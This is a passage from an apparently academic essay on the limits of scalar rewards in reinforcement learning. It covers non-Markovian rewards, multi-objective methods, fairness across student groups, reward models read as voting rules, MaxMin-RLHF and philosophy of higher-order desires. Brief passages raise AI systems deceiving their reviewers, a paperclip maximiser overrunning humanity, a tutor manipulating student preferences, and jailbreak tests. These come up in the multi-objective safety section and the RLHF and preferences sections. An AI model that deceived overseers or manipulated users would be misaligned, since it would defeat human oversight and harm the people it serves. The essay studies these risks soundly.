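The result about risk is closer to the per-student criterion. Suppose one tutor reliably gets a student through 5 problems, while another gets the student through 11 half the time and none the other half. The second tutor has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious teacher may prefer the first. Averaging the square roots of the totals captures this caution, since the first tutor then scores about 2.24 (√5) and the second about 1.66 (half of √11).

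Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce this square-root transformation across all conceivable sequences of states and actions. This is because two Markov rewards that rank every such sequence in the same order can have returns that differ only in zero point and unit, and taking the square root changes more than those.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one history leads to each state. Recording the full history in the state makes any environment a tree, so this exception amounts to the scalar reply. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. This objection seems weaker when the state only has to hold a running total, because a program can count solved problems and take the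 square root at the end without a model of the student.

Skalse and Abate also study what they call modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does happen. Their example is an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A similar instruction for a tutor would be that the student should always be able to continue without the tutor, even if the student never does.

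In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the modal task does. But no single reward does this in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no difference to the ranking. A designer using ordinary rewards would have to work out again for each new class which situations leave students able to continue alone. This doesn't rule out a learner that estimates those possibilities itself, and Skalse and Abate outline a way to build one.

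### Objectives that discount the future differently

Progress needed tonight loses most of its value if it comes a week late, while independence is worth nearly as much next week as today. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies what happens when a designer combines objectives like these.

Pitis uses the example of a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding up the two objectives gives these totals:

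| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, and again prefers to play first and work later. The person ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. A tutor could put off a student's independence in the same way, explaining everything today and always planning to start giving hints tomorrow.

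Pitis proves that this is a general problem. If a combination of objectives ignores history, it cannot meet four conditions at once. First, each objective and the combination must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Second, today's ranking of tomorrow's choices must match tomorrow's ranking. Third, two options that rank equally under every objective must rank equally under the combination. Fourth, the combination must work for any set of objectives and take each one into account.

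The axioms and the indifference condition force the combination to be a weighted sum with fixed weights, a result Pitis takes from the economist John Harsanyi. To stay consistent over time, this sum would have to discount the future at the same rate as every one of its objectives, so fixed weights work when the objectives share a single discount rate but not when their rates differ.

Pitis solves this by letting each objective's weight shrink at its own discount rate. After one day of play, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work falls from 1 to 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person starts work as planned. This adds only one number per objective to the state.

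Pitis's solution still gives the agent a scalar reward, so the theorem counts only against rewards without memory. The solution also weakens a biological argument by Vamplew and colleagues, who claim that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's solution suggests that one signal could combine them if their weights depended on past events.

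However, it doesn't settle whose priorities should govern the future. The shrinking weights commit the person to the preferences they had on the first day. If a tutor taught a child for ten years, the weights chosen in the first year would still apply in the last. Pitis argues against this over long periods, because preferences change, and proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades.

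### Changing priorities and finding mistakes

Vamplew and colleagues give practical reasons for using vector rewards that would apply even if a suitable scalar always existed. One is that priorities change. Suppose a tutor trains with a weight of 0.7 on progress and 0.3 on independence. A policy that scores (1, 0) on progress and independence and another that scores (0.7, 0.7) both total 0.7. After the exams, the school reverses the weights. The first policy's total falls to 0.3 and the second's stays at 0.7, but a learner that kept only the original totals can't distinguish them.

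A learner that receives the two scores separately can follow the best policy for today's weights while learning about policies suited to other weights. Vamplew and colleagues call this multi-policy learning and say it lets a system adapt almost immediately when priorities change. The advantage seems real but limited. A designer could get some of it with a scalar reward by including the current weights in the state and varying them during training. Neither approach helps when the school discovers a value that nobody measured. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a newly identified objective may require changes to the system.

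They also concede that a learner with one scalar reward might develop separate internal signals, just as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they see no reason to wait for this to happen if designers can supply the signals directly.

Their safety argument begins by comparing the pebble collector from *Reward is enough* to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and, to do so, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. A second objective for human safety might prevent that, but so might a large enough penalty in a scalar reward, and both depend on the designer anticipating the danger. The comparison is better evidence that leaving values out is dangerous than that each value needs its own number.

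Vamplew and colleagues argue more persuasively that estimating each objective separately makes a system's decisions easier to inspect. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. With separate estimates, the system can detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar and refer the decision to a person or shut down. If there is no time for that, people can later review which objectives it sacrificed and how other trade-offs would have turned out. A tutoring system could similarly report that it predicted an explanation would raise progress and reduce independence, which would give a teacher more information than a single expected score.

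One proposal is a cycle in which the system learns policies for many possible trade-offs, selects and carries out one of them, and then adjusts after a review. Its proponents have not shown experimentally that this reduces accidents, and they acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its reviewers or reason in ways that people can't follow.

### Values with no common measure

So far, the school has always been able to say how good a pair of scores is, but some philosophers think this is sometimes impossible. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) explains that incommensurable items lack a common measure, though philosophers use the word for several related ideas.

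*Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a weaker sense of incommensurability from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, a person can say which of two things is better but not by how much. A defender of scalar reward can accept this, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern method doesn't require a natural unit for independence or progress.

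In the stronger sense, neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good either, as with the parent who couldn't choose between better maths and more confidence. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it seem better than the musical one, a pattern that no scalar return can reproduce.

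Andersson and Hsieh describe several replies to Raz's argument, with different consequences for reward design. Some philosophers think that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, but that we don't know enough to tell. On that view, the right number exists and the designer should keep looking for it.

Others, including John Broome, think the phrase "at least as good as" is vague in the way "bald" is. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and there may be no exact weight at which independence outweighs progress. A designer who accepts this could treat a range of weights as acceptable and check whether the tutor's behavior changes within that range.

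Ruth Chang has a different explanation. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal, but we can still compare them. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks that one small drop in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, she concludes that he must be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics dispute the claim about small drops.

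If Chang is right, a plain vector doesn't capture our values either. Suppose creativity has one entry for music and another for sculpture. Mozart scores higher on music and a bad sculptor scores higher on sculpture, so Pareto dominance alone leaves them unranked, even though Mozart is clearly more creative. A utility function would rank them correctly, but it would also rank Mozart against Michelangelo or score them as exactly equal. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each artist a range of values instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either.

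Incommensurability needn't make choice irrational, however. Boot (2017) notes that Raz considers it pervasive but still thinks people can justify their choices rationally. According to the forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, values can be incommensurable even when a person can compare the options that involve them. Someone with no general rate of exchange between justice and mercy may still know which of two sentences is better for a particular offender.

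This gives vector rewards a more modest role. A system that has learned several policies can show the parent what each would do for her son's maths and his confidence. She can then choose between them, as someone might choose between a career in law and one playing the clarinet, without first saying how many marks his confidence is worth.

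## The case that one reward cannot stand for many people or for fairness among them

A school that chooses one tutor for a whole class has to decide how much each student's gains count, while a parent choosing a tutor for her son does not. Reinforcement learning makes this decision implicitly, because it maximises expected return, which counts a point of reward the same whoever gets it.

### Who gains and who loses

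The background section described two styles of hint. Style 1 raises scores by 10 points for group A, the 80% of students who read fluently, and lowers them by 5 points for group B, who are still learning the language. Style 2 raises everyone's scores by 6 points.

| How the school compares the styles | Style 1 | Style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over students | 7 | 6 |
| Average of the two groups, equally weighted | 2.5 | 6 |
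| Result for the worse-off group | −5 | 6 |

Style 1 wins only under the first rule, which is the one an ordinary reward implements. The average would also be 7 if a different 20 students lost points each week through bad luck, so it doesn't show that the same classmates lose every time.

Some of this conflict would disappear if the tutor knew each student's reading level. Maximising expected return would then lead it to use style 1 with group A and style 2 with group B, for an average gain of 9.2. The conflict remains when the tutor can't tell the groups apart, or when something is scarce. Suppose a school has 100 hours of human tutoring to give out, and an hour raises a fluent reader's score by 3 points and another student's by 2. Maximising the average gives every hour to the fluent readers, however much the system knows about each student.

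A scalar reward can implement the second rule in the table if the designer counts each point in group B four times, because group B is a quarter the size of group A. Under any weighting, style 1 wins only if group A has more than about 73% of the total weight.

The worst-off rule is harder to imitate with fixed weights. If a style 3 raises A's scores by 4 and B's by 12, the worst-off rule still picks style 2, whose lowest result is 6. But in a weighted sum, style 2 beats style 3 only if group A has more than 75% of the weight, and it beats style 1 only if group A has less than 73%, so no fixed weights pick style 2. The mixed lesson policy in the previous section lost under every weighting for the same reason, with two values in place of two groups.

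### What fairness could mean

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a measure of group parity from work on robot assistants. It is the difference between the probability that members of a group receive a certain treatment and the probability that everyone else does. If a tutor gives hints to fluent readers on 60% of turns and to their classmates on 45%, the gap is 0.15.

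Equal treatment can produce unequal results. Style 1 gives everyone the same hints, but its results differ by 15 points. A small gap in results also does not mean that the tutor is good, since a tutor that lowered every score by 5 points would have no gap.

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but the definition doesn't specify who counts as similar. A tutoring system that records only answers can't distinguish a fluent reader from a language learner if their last ten answers are the same. Reuel and Ma also describe calibrated fairness, which applies when people compete for something. If one student would benefit more than another from an extra hour 60% of the time, that student should get the hour 60% of the time. A system that maximises expected benefit could give that student the hour every time.

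Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in an earlier paper also titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for the learning process itself. They worry about the people a system practises on, such as job applicants whom it turns down while it is still learning whom to hire. Their rule is that the learner must never favour a worse action over a better one:

$$Q^*(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \Pr(a'\mid s)$$

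Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rule must hold in every round, with high probability.

The rule can make learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a corridor of states. At each state the learner can step right, towards the far end, or left, which sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, both moves are equally good everywhere, and the rule requires the learner to choose them equally often. The learner can't exclude this possibility until it reaches the last state, so it has to move at random until it steps right many times in a row. With 10 states that takes about 1,000 steps on average, and with 30 states about a billion. A learner without the rule could reach the end of the 30-state corridor in 29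 steps by always stepping right.

If the learner may favour an action that is only slightly worse than another, learning time grows polynomially with the number of states, though still exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the learner looks. Letting the learner choose a worse action with slightly higher probability than a better one doesn't bring the same improvement.

Jabbari and colleagues show that some optimal policy always satisfies their rule, so the rule restricts how a system learns but doesn't require it to give up any return in the end. They also call it a minimal requirement, because a learner could favour one group whenever that group was better and choose between the two at random whenever the other was better.

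The rule doesn't address the problem with the two styles of hint. It compares actions by their expected return. If the reward is the average score, style 1 is the better action, so a learner that followed the rule could never favour style 2. The rule protects people who are themselves the options, such as job applicants, from a learner's premature guesses, but it doesn't help people whom the reward undervalues.

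### Building fairness into the objective

A designer can instead have the tutor maximise a social welfare function, which combines the students' results. Reuel and Ma describe three conditions that researchers have placed on such functions. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter which person gets which result. Equity means that moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same. Efficiency means that an outcome everyone prefers must rank higher, which rules out closing a gap by lowering every score.

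Vamplew and colleagues, in their overview of multi-objective methods, give two examples, the generalised Gini function and Nash welfare:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,v_i^{\uparrow}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{NSW}(\mathbf v)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i\right)^{1/d}$$

The vector **v** lists the results of d people or groups, and the arrow means the results are sorted from lowest to highest. The Gini weights decrease along the list, so the lowest result counts most. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two groups, style 1 scores 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 10 = −0.5, and style 2 scores 6. Weights of 1 and 0 give the worst-off rule, and equal weights give the plain average.

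Nash welfare multiplies the results, so it needs positive numbers. Suppose group A starts at 60 points and group B at 50. Style 1 takes them to 70 and 45, for a Nash welfare of 56.1, and style 2 takes them to 66 and 56, for 60.8. Doubling one group's scores would multiply the Nash welfare of both styles by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on the scale of each group's test. But this calculation counts each group once. If it counts each of 100 students instead, style 1 scores higher, at 64.1 to 63.9, because 80 of the students are in group A.

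A related family of functions has an adjustable parameter, α. It adds up a transformed version of each person's result x:

$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\neq 1),\qquad U(x)=\log x\quad(\alpha=1)$$

This measure equals the ordinary total when α is 0, ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does when α is 1, and approaches the worst-off rule as α grows. For the 100 students, style 1 scores highest at α = 1 and style 2 at α = 2, and the designer again has to choose α.

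### Why ordinary algorithms struggle with welfare functions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a recursion, in which the value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

This works because the best way to continue doesn't depend on the rewards collected so far. A welfare function that isn't a weighted sum usually breaks this property.

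Suppose a tutor teaches two students over two lessons, and the school wants the lower of their two total scores to be as high as possible. In the second lesson, the tutor can either give the first student 2 points or give the second student 1 point. If the first lesson gave the students 3 and 0 points, helping the second student is better, since the totals become 3 and 1 instead of 5 and 0. If the first lesson gave them 0 and 3, helping the first student is better. The tutor has the same options in both cases, but the best one depends on the first lesson's scores, so an algorithm cannot compute the value of the second lesson without knowing them.

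Applying the welfare function at each step doesn't solve this. When a lesson helps only one student, the lower of the two gains is 0, so a tutor that helped each student in turn would get no reward, even though both students end up with points. Vamplew and colleagues therefore apply the function to accumulated returns.

Giving the reward at the end, as in the previous section, answers part of this objection. If the school wants to maximise the sum of the logarithms of students' final scores, it can reward the tutor at the end of each student's course with the logarithm of that student's score. An ordinary algorithm that maximises average reward will then give extra weight to students with low scores.

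Gini functions and the worst-off rule don't split up this way, because each student's weight depends on how the others did. The designer would again have to treat the whole class as one episode, now with a running total for every student, which would make learning much harder. Vamplew and colleagues note that most work on multi-objective algorithms deals with two to four objectives, but a class might have thirty students.

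### How one reward model combines many judges

All of this assumes the school can measure how much each group gains. For qualities such as tact, designers usually rely on a reward model trained on judges' choices, and the judges often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the judges that the reward model has no information about.

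In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices makes it mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

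Suppose 80% of users are well off and rate an answer 9 out of 10 if it mentions the grant and 10 if it doesn't. The other 20% rate it 10 if it mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't. The average rating is 9.2 with the grant and 8 without it, but 80% of users choose the answer without the grant when they compare the two. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best when the answer that omits the grant scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the trained system achieves. Here it is 9.2/8, or 1.15.

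If the low-income users had rated the answer without the grant 9 instead of 0, omitting the grant would be better on average, 9.8 to 9.2, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model does rank answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The method can therefore handle disagreement that resembles noise, but not a group that cares intensely about one particular answer.

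### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two answers, a reward model doesn't always give the highest score to the one most people prefer. Suppose judges compare a plain hint, a glossed hint that explains the difficult words, and a wordier copy of the glossed hint. Sixty per cent of judges rank the plain hint first, the glossed one second and the wordy one last. The other 40% rank the glossed hint first, the wordy one second and the plain one last. The table shows how often each hint wins if judges compare every pair equally often.

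| Hint | Against plain | Against glossed | Against wordy copy | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Glossed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Wordy copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The glossed hint gets the highest score, although most judges prefer the plain one. To see why, consider what training does to the score r of one answer y. If the model predicts fewer wins for y than it had in the data, raising r improves the fit, and if it predicts more, lowering r does. Training therefore settles where the two totals match:

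$$\sum_{z\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the answer's total share of wins against the other answers z. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average wins. Ranking by average wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the equivalence for reward models that have unlimited data and can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines.

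No set of scores could fit all the data in the table. Everyone prefers the glossed hint to its copy, so the glossed hint would have to score far above the copy. The plain hint would have to score higher still, so it should beat the copy almost every time, but it wins only 60% of those comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can describe every individual's choices and still fail to describe the population's.

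Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad support over answers that divide people, and in this example it helps the minority. Critics say it rewards blandness. It also won't help a small enough group. If the split were 80 to 20, for example, the plain hint would win on average too.

But reward models share the rule's known weaknesses. Without the wordy copy, the plain hint would outscore the glossed hint by 60% to 40%. Adding the copy, which nobody prefers to the glossed hint, reverses the result. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the data can affect the scores.

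Judges can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer the wordy copy to the glossed hint, the glossed hint's average would fall to 40%, and the plain hint would win with 60%.

Small choices about the data can change the voting rule. If nobody compares the plain hint with the wordy copy, the plain hint ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly notes that the result of standard training depends on which comparisons the dataset includes. Some developers replace the judges' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The plain hint then wins both of its head-to-head votes, and the votes of the other 40% have no effect on the result.

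Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In the public dataset they used, judges compared half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. The researchers then gave the trained models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness.

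The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so disagreement shows up as a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is good evidence that a single score had hidden a conflict in the data. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect a group of people.

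### MaxMin-RLHF and later work

The best-known attempt to protect groups dates from 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove what they call an impossibility result. They compare the policy that standard training produces with the policy that would suit a particular group best, judging both by that group's own reward. Their lower bound on the shortfall is proportional to

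$$\epsilon\,\bigl(1-\eta(u)\bigr)$$

where η(u) is the share of group u in the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual.

If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can be ideal for both, whatever reward produced it. The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose also produces a single policy, so it too must fall short for at least one group. Calling the theorem an "impossibility" result therefore overstates it. The theorem is more useful for showing that the shortfall depends on a group's share of the data.

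Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each judge to the model that best predicts that judge's choices, retrains each model on its own judges, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_u\right]$$

together with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

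In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate judges with different tastes. As the majority grew from half of the judges to ten times the minority's number, a single reward model became less accurate at predicting the minority's preferences.

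| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

By the last row, the model's accuracy for the minority had fallen below 50%, which is worse than chance. On the same dataset, policies trained with the new method beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. With a single reward model and a 10:1 split, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

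These results show that a majority's preferences can override a minority's, but they are weaker evidence that the new method resolves real conflicts. Programs supplied the preferences, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts. A review can be both positive and short, so the groups in the first test didn't have to give up much. Groups that wanted opposite things would be a harder test.

Comparing the groups' rewards is also questionable. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, since only differences between scores affect the fit. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst off under the method. The method therefore relies on a comparison between people that their choices don't supply.

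*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found a more practical weakness by repeating the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The older method came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%. Because it learns each group's reward from that group's data alone, its estimates are least reliable for small groups, which are often the ones it is meant to protect. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns features of good answers from everyone's data and gives each group its own weights on them. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the older method. Sharing features should help most when groups want many of the same things, and least when a minority cares about something that appears only in its own few comparisons.

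Other results suggest that a reward model can fail even where people agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Standard training can lead such a model to rank one answer above another even when every judge prefers the second. A more flexible model might avoid this error, since the theorem depends on the restriction to weighted sums.

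### Does the fault lie with the reward?

Casper and colleagues write that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans", and they list this among the fundamental problems of learning from human feedback. In an appendix, they call the point trivial and describe it as a limitation of AI alignment in general. If 60% of an AI tutor's students want plain hints and 40% want hints with explanatory notes, but the tutor has to give everyone the same hint, some students will be disappointed however the developers trained it.

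Voting theory supports this reply. Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any ranking of the answers has to overrule at least one of these majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of judges grows. This must depend on how varied the judges are, because people who all agree never produce a cycle. *Differential Voting* (2026) points to Arrow's theorem, which implies that no way of combining rankings can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

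Halpern and colleagues discuss a method that doesn't use a scalar reward, Nash learning from human feedback. It works directly with the comparisons and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. It can handle the cycle by choosing among the three answers at random. But in the example of the three hints, it would give everyone the plain hint, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Borda count inside an ordinary reward model served the minority better, so a scalar reward doesn't always favour the majority, and dropping it doesn't make a system fair.

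The reply is weaker as a defence of current practice. Disagreement forces someone to choose a rule for settling it, but developers who train a standard reward model may not know that they have chosen one. *Differential Voting* shows that different training objectives correspond to different voting rules, so developers could choose a rule deliberately and disclose it to the public.

The reply also assumes that everyone must get the same answer, but a tutor can give different students different hints. If the reward model receives a student's reading level along with the conversation, one scalar function can score the plain hint higher for some students and the glossed hint higher for others. In cases like this, the problem is missing information, not the use of a single number. Adding the information has drawbacks, since a family may not want a tutoring company to know its income, and a system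 that guesses will sometimes be wrong.

Personalised answers don't help with decisions that students have to share, such as who gets the 100 hours of human tutoring. For these, the school needs a welfare function and needs to know how much each group would gain. It can't learn the gains from comparisons between answers, so it has to measure them another way.

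## The case that higher-order values are not rewards at all

A school that measured every student's gains would still have to decide which of a student's wishes to serve. Suppose a student stuck on a fractions problem wants the answer now, but also wants to become someone who doesn't need to ask. The earlier examples counted the second wish as later independence, an outcome to weigh against progress tonight. That covers the ability she hopes to gain, but she may also think that her craving for the answer shouldn't decide what she does. Some philosophers treat this thought as a judgement on her desires. If they are right, giving it a separate reward may misrepresent it.

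### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting the answer, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. He was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, explains the difference with Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about what it's like to crave heroin. The man wants the craving but may not want to act on it, in which case he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

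The student has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to understand to win out over her desire to finish. If she copies the answer anyway, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. According to Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt, the addict's will isn't free because "it is not the will that he wants to have". Frankfurt calls someone without second-order volitions a wanton. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes a wanton addict who has no view about whether his desire to take the drug or his desire to abstain should win.

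Imagine three students who press a "show the answer" button equally often. One is happy to take shortcuts, one is ashamed of taking them, and one has never thought about it. A reward fitted to their button presses would be the same for all three, so a tutor would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what they say about their study habits.

### Wanting something and judging it worth wanting

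Watson objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. Including it in the student's conflict adds a competing desire without explaining why that one should prevail. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson considers this arbitrary. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles explain having the will one wants as identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's desires.

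Watson starts instead from the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no merit at all in doing it. More often, people see some good in both options but want one more strongly than they think it deserves. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. On this view, the student first judges that working through the problem is worth doing, and her wish to act on that motive follows from the judgement.

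Watson illustrates this with decision theory, in which a person gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest expected number. On the view he takes from David Hume, reason only does the calculation, while on the view he takes from Plato, it also sets the numbers for the outcomes. A reinforcement learner fits Hume's view because the reward supplies those numbers, and the algorithm works equally well whether they record how badly the student wants the answer or how much she thinks it is worth.

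This is a good argument against inferring a reward from cravings, but a weaker one against rewards in general. Watson describes a person's values as a system that ranks outcomes by worth and, together with beliefs about probabilities, leads to a judgement about what to do. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function can represent it. Watson allows for conflicts that a person can't resolve, but those raise the problem of incomplete preferences, which also affects first-order desires.

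Watson's distinction also leaves the designer with the hard problem of telling which attitudes are values. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that unless Watson can say why values deserve priority over desires, he has only moved the endless series from desires to values. A student's calm statement in September that she wants to be independent might express her parents' ambitions. Watson acknowledges that attitudes absorbed in childhood can sound like values even when a person no longer sees any justification for them.

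### From preferences to the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats people's preferences as an adequate account of their values and as what an AI system should satisfy.

They begin by pointing out that a preference contains little information. "She prefers the hint to the solution" only ranks two options. A tutor can't tell from it whether she enjoys puzzles, wants to learn, or is afraid that her teacher will notice copying. These reasons lead to different choices in new situations. If the teacher stops checking homework, she loses her reason to prefer the hint only if she was afraid of being caught.

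Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty and helpfulness, and that applying these values takes more than checking for a feature. To decide whether a hint to a student was helpful, for example, a judge has to work out what the student was trying to do and whether the hint contributed to it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options separately under each value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. A scalar reward represents only the result of the weighing, without the reasons for it.

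They also argue that expected utility theory provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. It describes how to act on preferences and requires them to be consistent, but a consistent preference for humiliating slow learners would meet that requirement.

Finally, preferences change. Someone may learn new facts, think harder, or deliberately take up an activity to learn to appreciate it. A system could try to predict what a person would want with better information, but this doesn't cover every case. Suppose a student who wanted to be a mathematician becomes a musician, and neither preference rests on a mistake. If a tutor serves only her current preferences, it has a reason to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If it instead adds up her past, present and future preferences, it needs weights for them, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

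Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate request, and it lets those values change through reflection without manipulating them. A human tutor's role works somewhat like this, since few people think a tutor fails by refusing to do a student's homework.

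This seems right about what a tutor should aim for, but it is less clear that it rules out a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks, such as maths homework, in which people are willing to trade off their values. Their objection therefore applies more to a tutor that works with a student for years than to one that helps with a single assignment. They also observe that raters who train language models usually judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so the raters' choices are already evidence about what an assistant's role requires. The training they recommend for general assistants still relies on human judgements of good assistance, which developers could convert into a reward.

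### What a list of utilities leaves out

People value some things as means to others, and a utility function can hide this too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she values not having flu. A utility function can record how much she values each, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps her avoid flu.

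He proposes calculating an outcome's value from its own worth and its effects:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

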